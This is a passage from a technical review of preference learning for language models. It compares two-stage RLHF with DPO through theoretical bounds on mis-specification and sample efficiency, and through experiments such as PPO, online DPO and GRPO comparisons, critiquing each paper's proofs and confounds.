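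Swamy and colleagues also reject the idea that fresh samples help by themselves, because a reward model trained on the old data supplies all the new labels. But when the policy class is too small, relabelled samples can improve the policy just by changing which pairs DPO compares. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points fits this explanation too. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset may be far too small for the gap to start closing.

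In the experiment with GPT-4o labels, the second stage did no better than ordinary DPO when it started from the summarisation model, but it produced a further gain when it started from the DPO policy. Shi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that online DPO hardly helps when the policy is mis-specified, though only the first result supports this.

The comparison between the reward models also has a weakness, because part of the difference in held-out accuracy could come from the training settings. The ordinary reward model used ten times the learning rate of the DPO models and half the batch size. Swamy and colleagues chose DPO's low learning rate because it gave better performance, but a setting that produces good summaries may not produce the best classifier.

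### Making checking as hard as writing

If the hypothesis is right, RLHF's advantage should disappear when checking a response is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. With so few tokens, a policy hardly has to plan ahead, and the soft values nearly equal the rewards. In this setting, the second stage of RLHF raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

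The other test kept the full-length summaries but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To compute this score, a reward model would have to encode the human summary for each post, and a policy that encoded it could write it out. The second stage gave no improvement, but another pass of DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

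Both results matched the predictions, and the two-word test is the more convincing. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summary of a new post, and a poor reward model would give no improvement under almost any hypothesis. But the two-word test changed the source of the data as well as the response length, since GPT-4o wrote the training pairs. Shorter responses also make $\pi^*$ easier to represent, so neither test distinguishes a policy that is hard to learn from one that the policy class doesn't contain.

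Swamy and colleagues give more evidence that checking summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. However, they sampled these summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's outputs very similar, so there may have been few better summaries for a better reward model to choose.

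### Ranking responses without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one part of this account, the claim that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses badly because the network also has to learn to write good ones. They prove that a network can judge responses well without being able to write good ones, contrary to what that explanation implies.

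Suppose every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect, and a policy is constructed by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the policy ranks them perfectly. But the total probability of a correct response has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so it may still be negligible if it was negligible under the reference policy.

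Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a network of points) that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and an ordinary reward model 98.0%. The policy used to compute the implicit reward generated no valid routes, even for the graphs it had trained on.

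The theorem shows that a suitable distribution exists, but not that a small network can represent it. The distribution in the proof has the same form as $\pi^*$, so its next-token probabilities can be as hard to compute as those in Lin and colleagues' example. A policy can rank responses correctly without matching that distribution exactly, but policy mis-specification can lower its value even when its ranking accuracy is perfect. In the two-token example with a fixed first token, DPO's implicit rewards were 0.04 and 1.06 for the good responses and about −0.85 for both bad ones. The policy therefore ranked every good response above every bad one, but its value was 0.52, although 0.60 was possible within the class.

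*Ultra-DPO* (2026) found a similar separation on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. As DPO moved further from the reference policy, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, but its win rate peaked and then fell. In a run of two-stage RLHF, the learned reward and the win rate rose together, but DPO had the higher win rate when both methods had moved a similarly small distance from the reference policy.

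### Why implicit rewards depend on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues offer another explanation for poor implicit rewards. A language model turns text into an internal vector, its *hidden representation*, before computing an output. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. An ordinary reward model applies one linear layer to the vector $h$ of the whole response. If training changes only that layer, a step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$ changes the reward of another response $y$ by

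$$\Delta r(y)=c\;h(y)^\top\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big),\qquad c>0.$$

The reward of $y$ rises if its vector is more aligned with that of the preferred response, even if the two responses share no words.

An implicit reward depends on the specific tokens in a response. In the simplest case, each response is a single token, which the model scores by multiplying the token's output vector with the hidden representation of the prompt. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, and the normalising term cancels in that difference. If the hidden representations are fixed, a training step therefore changes only the output vectors of the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep equal implicit rewards, so the model can't rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%, while an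 ordinary reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer responses, raising the probability of one wording can even lower that of a paraphrase, because words that fit the same context compete for probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by training four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers to new prompts, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked the paraphrases backwards.

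The differences were smaller on real datasets. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. Token-level shifts change the wording or the language but mostly keep the same kind of content, and domain shifts change the subject. The table gives ranking accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
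|---|---|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest support for the theory comes from RewardMATH, where, under a token-level shift, the implicit reward fell almost to chance on new solutions to mathematical problems. But after training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards did 10 points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Sensitivity to tokens doesn't explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues offer no other explanation.

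They also tested whether two differences in how the models compute their scores explained the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden representations of unfinished text, and it subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy. They trained ordinary reward models on unfinished text and removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, but neither difference accounted for the gap.

In both the theorem and the paraphrase experiment, the two kinds of model fit the training pairs perfectly, so the failure on paraphrases isn't caused by a policy class that is too small. The models differ in which of the many perfect fits training finds, and comparisons that included the missing words could change the result.

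### Where the two accounts conflict

The disagreement is about why ordinary reward models predict held-out preferences better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that it is because a policy has to learn something more complex. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is a counterexample, because writing a solution was far harder than checking one, yet the implicit reward was still slightly more accurate. One synthetic task can't rule out that the complexity of writing sometimes matters, but it does show that writing can be harder than checking without making an implicit reward inaccurate.

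The accounts don't conflict over the final policies. Razin and colleagues accept that such a gap may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and suggest sensitivity to tokens could be another cause. A policy trained to raise the probability of one good wording while lowering that of its paraphrases could well be worse than one trained on a reward that scores them all highly.

Very short responses could help distinguish the explanations. Razin and colleagues prove their result for one-token responses, where Swamy and colleagues expect RLHF to have no advantage. The small gain on two-word summaries fits Swamy and colleagues' prediction better. However, that test measured win rates rather than ranking accuracy, and it didn't separate summaries with familiar words from those with new ones. If RLHF had an advantage only on new words, sensitivity to tokens would be the better explanation.

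### Whether a model can check its own work

Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how much easier checking is than writing for models of equal size. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons of models' responses to train them on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing fiction. The trained model's win rate against its starting point was 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This matched the paper's prediction, which was based on earlier findings that the gap between checking and writing grows with model size. But larger models may also benefit more from training for other reasons, and the test did not include a direct method for comparison.

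*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives evidence that rewards can be harder to represent than good policies. The experiment trained language models to judge a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers to hard mathematical problems. Training a judge of the same size had limited success, and its rewards did not improve the policy. The policy improved only when the judge was more capable than the policy; the main experiments used a judge with 32 billion parameters.

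For summaries, by contrast, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model smaller than the policy was good enough. Judging a summary requires little beyond the post, whereas judging a mathematical answer without a reference solution may require solving much of the problem. On tasks like that, a reward model of the same size as the policy may be weaker than the policy, although a network of that size might still be able to judge the answers well even if a training run fails to produce one.

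## How limited data changes the comparison

Even a reward model large enough to represent people's preferences exactly can learn them badly from too few comparisons. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta=1$. With 100 comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of this gap is typically off by about 0.23, which lowers the final policy's value by about 0.005 on average. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.023 and the average loss is 0.00005.

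The second stage of RLHF maximises the learned reward in the same way whether its error comes from a small class or a small dataset. Shi and colleagues therefore call the error from limited data an implicit representation gap. They assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward the model can learn, and bound the loss by

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\eta+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*],$$

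where $\eta$ is the shortfall from an inexact second stage. The other two terms measure how far the learned reward underrates the optimal policy's responses and overrates the trained policy's. For DPO, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $\eta$ is zero.

This error shrinks as the dataset grows. How fast it shrinks depends on how many weights a method must learn, which may differ between the two methods.

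### Rates when both classes contain their targets

When the true reward and the optimal policy are both realisable, the mis-specification terms drop out of the bounds that Nika and colleagues derive for linear rewards and log-linear policies. With $d_R$ reward features and $d_P$ policy features, and again leaving out logarithms and coverage factors, the shortfall $G$ in expected reward becomes

$$G_{\text{RLHF}}=D+\Theta\Big(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\Big),\qquad G_{\text{DPO}}=D+\Theta\Big(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\Big),$$

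where $D$ is again the expected reward lost because of the KL penalty.

The two rates differ in form because the proofs treat errors differently. With $n$ comparisons, a linear reward model estimates the reward gaps to within about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, and in the RLHF proof the loss can grow in proportion to that error. The DPO proof uses the curvature of the log-linear policies, so its loss grows with the squared error divided by $\beta$, which is about $d_P/(\beta n)$.

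For example, let both dimensions be 1,000 and $\beta=0.1$. With 10,000 comparisons, the RLHF term is 0.32 and the DPO term is 1. The two terms are equal at 100,000 comparisons. At a million, the RLHF term is 0.032 and the DPO term is 0.01. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems better with small samples and DPO with large ones. They add that RLHF has the smaller gap when $n$ is below the dimension, which they consider usual for language models.

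That last conclusion doesn't follow. When $n$ is less than $d_R$, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is greater than 1, but rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so every policy satisfies the bound. The DPO theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which grows with the square of $d_P$ if the comparisons cover every feature direction.

The general pattern is doubtful too. If the reward model and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear, the reward and policy classes match. Apart from limits on the size of the weights, the two methods then return the same policy, so neither can have an advantage at any sample size. The square-root rate for RLHF also can't be exact for large $n$ at a fixed $\beta$, because $G-D$ is by definition the loss in regularised value, and for both methods this loss is quadratic in the reward errors once they are small compared with $\beta$.

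A difference in dimension between the reward and the policy matters. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy needs 10,000, DPO has to learn a hundred times as many weights as the reward model from the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues expect the largest differences when each response is a sequence of decisions, and they extend both methods to that setting. The RLHF rate in that setting still depends on the reward dimension $d_R$, regardless of how many features the policy needs.

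### What the rates imply for beta and training time

Nika and colleagues also use their bounds to choose $\beta$. For DPO, a smaller $\beta$ reduces $D$ but increases $d_P/(\beta n)$. They balance the two terms by setting $\beta$ on the order of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. This gives DPO a rate of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which has the same dependence on $n$ as the RLHF bound. In RLHF, the developer can remove $D$ by setting $\beta$ to zero.

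This is hard to use as practical advice. If each parameter counts as a dimension, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 150 for a policy with 8 billion parameters and the 340,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, whereas experiments commonly use 0.1 or less. The parameter count is probably a poor measure of the effective dimension, but nobody has an obviously better number to use. Setting $\beta$ to zero in RLHF risks over-optimisation, which the RLHF bound accounts for only through its coverage factor, and that factor can be very large.

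The bounds also differ in training time. Each step of gradient descent on the reward model multiplies the remaining error by $1-1/n$. For DPO the factor is $1-\beta/n$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the DPO bound needs about ten times as many steps for the same proportional reduction. If $\beta$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, the number of steps in the DPO bound grows like $n^{1.5}$, compared with $n$ for the reward model. Convergence stays exponential, but its speed in the bound depends on $\beta$, although Nika and colleagues say that tuning $\beta$ would not affect DPO's convergence rate.

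### A sparse reward that needs a dense policy

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO needs more data even though both models have the same number of parameters. A response consists of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. Each model has $d$ weights for each token, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b).$$

Only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $w$ are non-zero, so the first token's weights are *sparse*. The second term uses a single feature of the whole response, which they define as

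$$\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+u^\top\psi(a),$$

where $u$ is *dense*, meaning that most of its entries are non-zero. The reference policy chooses $b$ in the same way after every $a$.

The optimal policy weights each first token by its soft value, which in this task is

$$v(a)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r^*(a,b)/\beta}\big]=\beta\,(w+u)^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

The policy's first-token weights are therefore $w+u$, which depend on all $d$ features, while the reward model needs only the $k$ non-zero weights in $w$. The reward model scores the finished response, so its input $\psi_1(a,b)$ already contains $u^\top\psi(a)$. For the policy, that term is the same for every possible second token and cancels when the second-token probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so it has to be included in the first-token weights instead.

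In this task the policy class still contains $\pi^*$. If the average over second tokens were a complicated non-linear function of $\psi(a)$, the log-linear policy class would exclude $\pi^*$, and DPO would be limited by policy mis-specification as well as by scarce data.

### How much data sparsity saves

To isolate the first token, Shi and colleagues give both models the correct second-token weights. They also use only responses that repeat one token twice. They measure the mean squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs and consider two ways for the reward model to exploit sparsity:

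- An $\ell_1$ penalty charges the model for the total absolute size of its weights. This pushes many weights to zero and is easy to compute. The error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.
- An $\ell_0$ constraint allows at most $k$ non-zero weights. The error is at most of order $k\log d/n$, but finding the best fit generally means trying every set of $k$ features.

They prove that DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. The table gives the values of these expressions for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, with all constants set to 1.

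| Comparisons | Reward model, $\ell_1$ | Reward model, $\ell_0$ | DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.035 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.0035 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.00035 | 0.01 |
| 7,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.000005 | 0.00014 |

The $\ell_1$ bound falls more slowly than the DPO bound as $n$ grows, so it can show an advantage for the reward model only while $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 29,000 here. For larger $n$, the comparison is inconclusive because the penalised reward model may do much better than its upper bound.

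The comparison below $n = 29{,}000$ has a further problem, because the proof of the DPO bound requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2\log d$, which is about 7 million in this example. Constants could change both figures, but the two ranges don't overlap when $d$ is large. The $\ell_1$ result therefore doesn't prove a separation, although Shi and colleagues present it as evidence of one. The $\ell_0$ result does prove a separation, with an error about 29 times smaller wherever the DPO bound applies. However, the $\ell_0$ method requires too much computation to be practical, because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 features out of 1,000.

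A method that takes less computation may have the same advantage as the $\ell_0$ constraint. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the $\ell_1$ penalty also reaches the faster rate, $k\log d/n$, under a condition on how the features vary across the data. Shi and colleagues, who take their basic estimation results from that paper, already assume that the compared responses vary by similar amounts in every feature direction. Under that assumption, the standard argument for $\ell_1$ penalties gives the faster rate in their task too, if the developer scales the penalty to the size of the features.

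### Where the advantage comes from

The reward model's advantage in this task depends on the penalty. Without the penalty, the reward model fits the gaps with weights $w+u$ plus a known term, where its inputs supply $u$ and it estimates $w$. DPO fits the same gaps by estimating $w+u$ directly. The two fits differ only by a shift in the weights, so apart from limits on the size of the weights, they predict the same reward gaps and lead to the same policy. Both have an error of order $d/n$.

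Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for any method of estimating the DPO policy, but that claim is too general. Two-stage RLHF with the sparse reward model also produces a log-linear policy from the same comparisons, and its error is of order $k\log d/n$. The lower bound must therefore exclude methods that use $u$, even though $u$ can be determined from the features. If the developer knew $u$, DPO could penalise the distance of its weights from $u$ instead of from zero, and would then reach the same rate as the reward model. Shi and colleagues use this kind of shifted penalty in their proof for the reward model.

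The developer of a language model would not know the equivalent of $u$. A reward model would still have an advantage if it could extract this information from the finished response, but the theorem covers only a task designed to make that possible.

Shi and colleagues also convert the reward errors into lost policy value, which adds a factor that grows with $d$. Their upper bound on this loss for RLHF with the $\ell_0$ constraint is $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, and their lower bound for DPO is $d^2/n$. In the example, these bounds prove that RLHF does better only between about 7 million and 29 million comparisons. The 29 million limit arises because the RLHF bound is loose. When the errors are small, the loss is quadratic in them, which tightens the bound to $kd\log d/n$ and keeps RLHF's advantage at a factor of about 29 for larger datasets. The DPO bound has a more serious weakness. In the proof,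 Shi and colleagues choose the vocabulary based on DPO's estimation error, so that the error does as much damage as possible. The bound therefore doesn't show that DPO would lose this much on a vocabulary fixed in advance.

### Whether real rewards are sparse

Yao and colleagues argue that people usually base their decisions on a few criteria. Someone buying a phone may care about price, camera quality and interface design, and ignore hundreds of other attributes. The researchers report that methods designed for sparse rewards predicted preferences better than widely used baselines, on both synthetic and language-model preference data. This result is consistent with people using few criteria, but a sparsity penalty can also improve predictions by reducing overfitting.

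A simple reward need not be sparse in a neural network's features. Suppose people care only about accuracy, and the network represents accuracy by a small change in each of 1,000 internal features. The reward depends on a single quality, but all 1,000 weights are non-zero. Rotating the features so that accuracy has its own coordinate would make the reward sparse, but the developer would have to know which rotation to use. Yao and colleagues treat the features as fixed, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs along with the rest of the reward model.

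The benefit also depends heavily on how sparse the reward is. Yao and colleagues prove that the best possible rate is of order $k\log(d/k)/n$. Ignoring constants, this is 38 times smaller than $d/n$ if 0.5% of the features matter, 7 times smaller if 5% matter, and 3 times smaller if 20% matter. Sparsity would therefore help much less if people's judgements drew on a substantial share of the features.

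### Learning from a few thousand comparisons

Shi and colleagues tested data efficiency on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. Starting from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), they trained DPO and an ordinary reward model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of each kind and evaluated them on 2,000 held-out samples. As the number of training comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of preference.

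This result supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it doesn't test the sparsity explanation, because both models minimised the ordinary preference loss. Without a sparsity penalty, the theorem predicts no difference between them. Both models reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data, so the gap came mostly from how they generalised.

The training settings may have contributed too. Shi and colleagues used the same settings for nearly all runs and say they did not tune them extensively, but DPO may need a lower learning rate than a reward model, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. Shi and colleagues also compared only the learned rewards, without training a policy against the reward model, so their experiment doesn't show how much the final policy would have gained.

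### New prompts and new responses

The bounds for the sparse task measure errors on the compared pairs, but a trained policy produces new responses, often to new prompts. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, their early results suggested that it generalised to such cases about as well as using an explicit reward model, but they called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the first systematic comparisons of explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs, but in over 90% of those on other datasets. Across the five settings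 with a distribution shift, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B, both before and after preference training. GPT-4 judged these responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

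The difference carried over to the final policy. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO and then ran two more rounds in which a reward model labelled new responses to new prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the new labels | Starting model | After DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
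| DPO's implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Both rewards used the same UltraFeedback comparisons, so the explicit model's larger gain was not due to extra human data. This gain is better evidence than ranking accuracy alone, but it comes from one small model.

In later UltraFeedback experiments by Razin and colleagues, the explicit reward model was well ahead even without a distribution shift, but it fell behind on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had not found such a large lead without a shift. They had tested mainly chat, instruction following and summarisation, and left code and reasoning to future work. The explicit reward model's advantage under distribution shift therefore seems to depend on what changes between training and testing. Lin and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons, so their results don't show whether a larger dataset would close the gap.

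## What experiments on language models show

In theory, two-stage RLHF should do better than DPO when the policy network is too small, and worse when the reward model is too small. Shi and colleagues tested both predictions on language models by restricting the two networks separately. Larger comparisons of the two methods usually also vary other things, such as the age of the data and the optimiser, so they are weaker evidence about mis-specification.

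### Restricting each network separately

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 5,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF and used the result as the reference policy. They treated an existing harmlessness reward model, also built on GPT-2 Large, as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly. They trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

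To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks (the repeated layers that make up the network). For a strong reward model, they used the true reward in RLHF. For a weak one, they trained only the last block and the output layer of a copy of the reference policy.

| Policy | Reward used by RLHF | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | True reward | RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled up the rewards |
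| Half frozen | True reward | RLHF ahead |
| Fully trained | Weak reward model | DPO ahead |
| Half frozen | Weak reward model | DPO ahead |

The results in the second and third rows match the theorems. In the last row, either method could perform better under the theory, and Shi and colleagues attribute the result to a very weak reward model.

The experiment used online DPO, which learned from fresh pairs and the exact preference probabilities that the true reward implies. The RLHF runs also used fresh pairs, with the squared loss on reward gaps in place of the usual reinforcement learning. In the first two rows, the methods had the same information and differed only in the loss, so the half-frozen result is a good test of whether the logistic loss lowers the policy's value when the policy is restricted. It does not test offline DPO.

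When the rewards were four times their normal size, RLHF pulled ahead even with none of the policy frozen, as one would expect because the logistic loss saturates. That lead is the baseline, so only the additional lead that appears when half the policy is frozen, at the same reward scale, can count as an effect of the restriction.

The third row has a more serious problem. The weak reward model learned from the dataset's labels of which response was safer, while DPO learned from the true reward's preferences. These may disagree, and if they do, a larger reward model would only match the dataset's labels more closely. A reward model trained on the same labels without freezing would have shown how much of the loss came from freezing. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a bad reward model hurts RLHF, but not that the reward model was bad because its reward class was small.

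Freezing layers shrinks the set of policies that training can reach, and the smaller set still contains the reference policy. Developers do something similar when they train only part of a network to save memory. But a half-frozen network differs from a smaller one because its frozen layers keep all the features they learned earlier. Half of GPT-2 Large's blocks still hold roughly 350 million adjustable parameters, probably enough to match the reward gaps of every pair sampled in training. Freezing can also slow training down. Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of two passes each, so a half-frozen policy might have fallen behind because it needed more steps, not because it couldn't represent a better policy.

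### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

Most larger experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the second stage of RLHF. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and makes small updates towards those that scored better than a second network predicted. It has many settings, and the results of early comparisons depended heavily on them.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and found that it beat PPO on all their tasks. In one, the model continued film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned more true reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy.

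Shi and colleagues cite DPO's advantage over PPO in this experiment as a case of reward mis-specification, because PPO's reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes over the data. But Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward, and DPO still did better. If PPO had maximised its objective, no policy in the same class could have earned more reward at the same divergence. DPO's policy earned more, so PPO hadn't reached its optimum. The reward model may also have been weak, but we can't tell from this experiment.

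Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, which they barely tuned, with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rate was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

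A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite, with PPO ahead of DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, human judges preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29% of the time, and called the rest ties.

The programming tasks are the most relevant because test cases supplied the reward, so there was no reward model to mis-specify. The table shows the percentage of APPS problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five generated programs. APPS is a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO trained on programs sampled from the model and labelled by the same tests. For problems where the model had found no correct solution, it used correct solutions from the dataset.

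| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, basic settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

With basic settings, PPO performed far worse than DPO. It performed better than DPO after it was changed to normalise its estimates of how good each response was, use larger batches and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The last change also altered the objective, since a moving reference policy allows the trained policy to move further from its starting point. PPO trained for 16 passes over the problems, while DPO trained for only one because more training made it worse.

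The results fit the theorem for a small policy class and an exact reward, but they also fit several other explanations. One experiment on a 13-billion-parameter model points to one of these, a mismatch between the training data and the reference policy. Starting from a model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, DPO solved 0.24% of problems on average, and PPO solved 13.8%. Starting from a fine-tuned model, whose outputs were closer to the training data, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO 15.1%. Most of the gap disappeared even though the network, and so the set of policies it could represent, stayed the same. But changing the reference policy also changes $\pi^*$, so the experiment doesn't rule out policy mis-specification.

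Xu and colleagues' safety experiments compared DPO with PPO using a learned reward model, so both methods relied on imperfect rewards. The policies were similarly safe, with 99.5% safe answers for PPO and 95.8% for DPO on Llama 2 7B, and PPO's answers were rated more helpful. Shi and colleagues cite these results as evidence that RLHF wins with a perfect reward, but the experiments did not test that condition.

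Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained policies with both methods on the same preference data. PPO did better by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general. They then tried larger reward models with PPO, which raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but made little difference elsewhere. This second experiment isolates the reward model better than the comparison of PPO with DPO, because the policy network and the optimiser stayed the same. It suggests that errors in the smaller reward model hurt performance in mathematics but did little harm on the other tasks. But larger networks also tend to learn more from the same comparisons, so the gain may reflect limited data as much as a small reward class.

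### The same rewards with fresh and stale data

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) removed one of the main confounds by giving every method the same source of rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

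The experiments tested GRPO alongside offline, semi-online and online versions of DPO. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. DPO trained on the best and worst response in each group, while GRPO used all the scores. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. Offline DPO used responses that the starting model had generated before training. Semi-online DPO used responses from a model that was refreshed only every few steps.

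The table gives accuracy on Math500, and two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The semi-online row refreshed the model every ten steps.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO used the same loss, network and source of labels, so most of the 23-point difference on AlpacaEval comes from using fresh responses generated by the model being trained, apart from any effect of the training settings. In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step, but on chat, training was too unstable at that interval.

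GRPO scored much higher than offline DPO, but online DPO closed nearly all of the gap, and each online method did better on some benchmarks. Comparing GRPO with offline DPO alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning. If the policy class had been far too small for these tasks, online DPO could still have trailed GRPO because of its logistic loss. The lack of a consistent gap suggests that this effect was small for a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model, though both methods could have fallen short of the best policy by similar amounts.

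Every chat run used a separate reward model, so the experiment can't show whether using one helps or hurts. *Ultra-DPO* points out that online DPO with labels from a reward model inherits that model's errors. Testing for reward mis-specification would require another DPO run, trained directly on the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

*Humanline* (2025) reviews similar findings. Online DPO closed much but not all of the gap with PPO, and PPO restricted to a fixed dataset performed about as well as offline DPO. Offline DPO's stale data seems to explain more of PPO's usual advantage than the choice between a direct and a two-stage method does.

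### How much depends on the optimiser and the starting model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs of Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with shared code and data for all methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 58.0% and offline DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% against 32.5%. Li did not run reinforcement learning on larger models, so the study can't show whether it keeps its advantage over DPO in them.

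DPO did relatively better on the smaller network, though one might expect it to do relatively worse there if that network were more mis-specified. This is evidence against policy mis-specification as the main cause, but it is weak, because a smaller model also produces fewer correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Li also gave the methods different objectives, with no KL penalty for GRPO and $\beta=0.1$ for DPO.

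Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, though these figures come from checkpoints after the first pass over the data. The choice of reinforcement-learning loss therefore mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. But none of the DPO variants Li tested was significantly better than the original.

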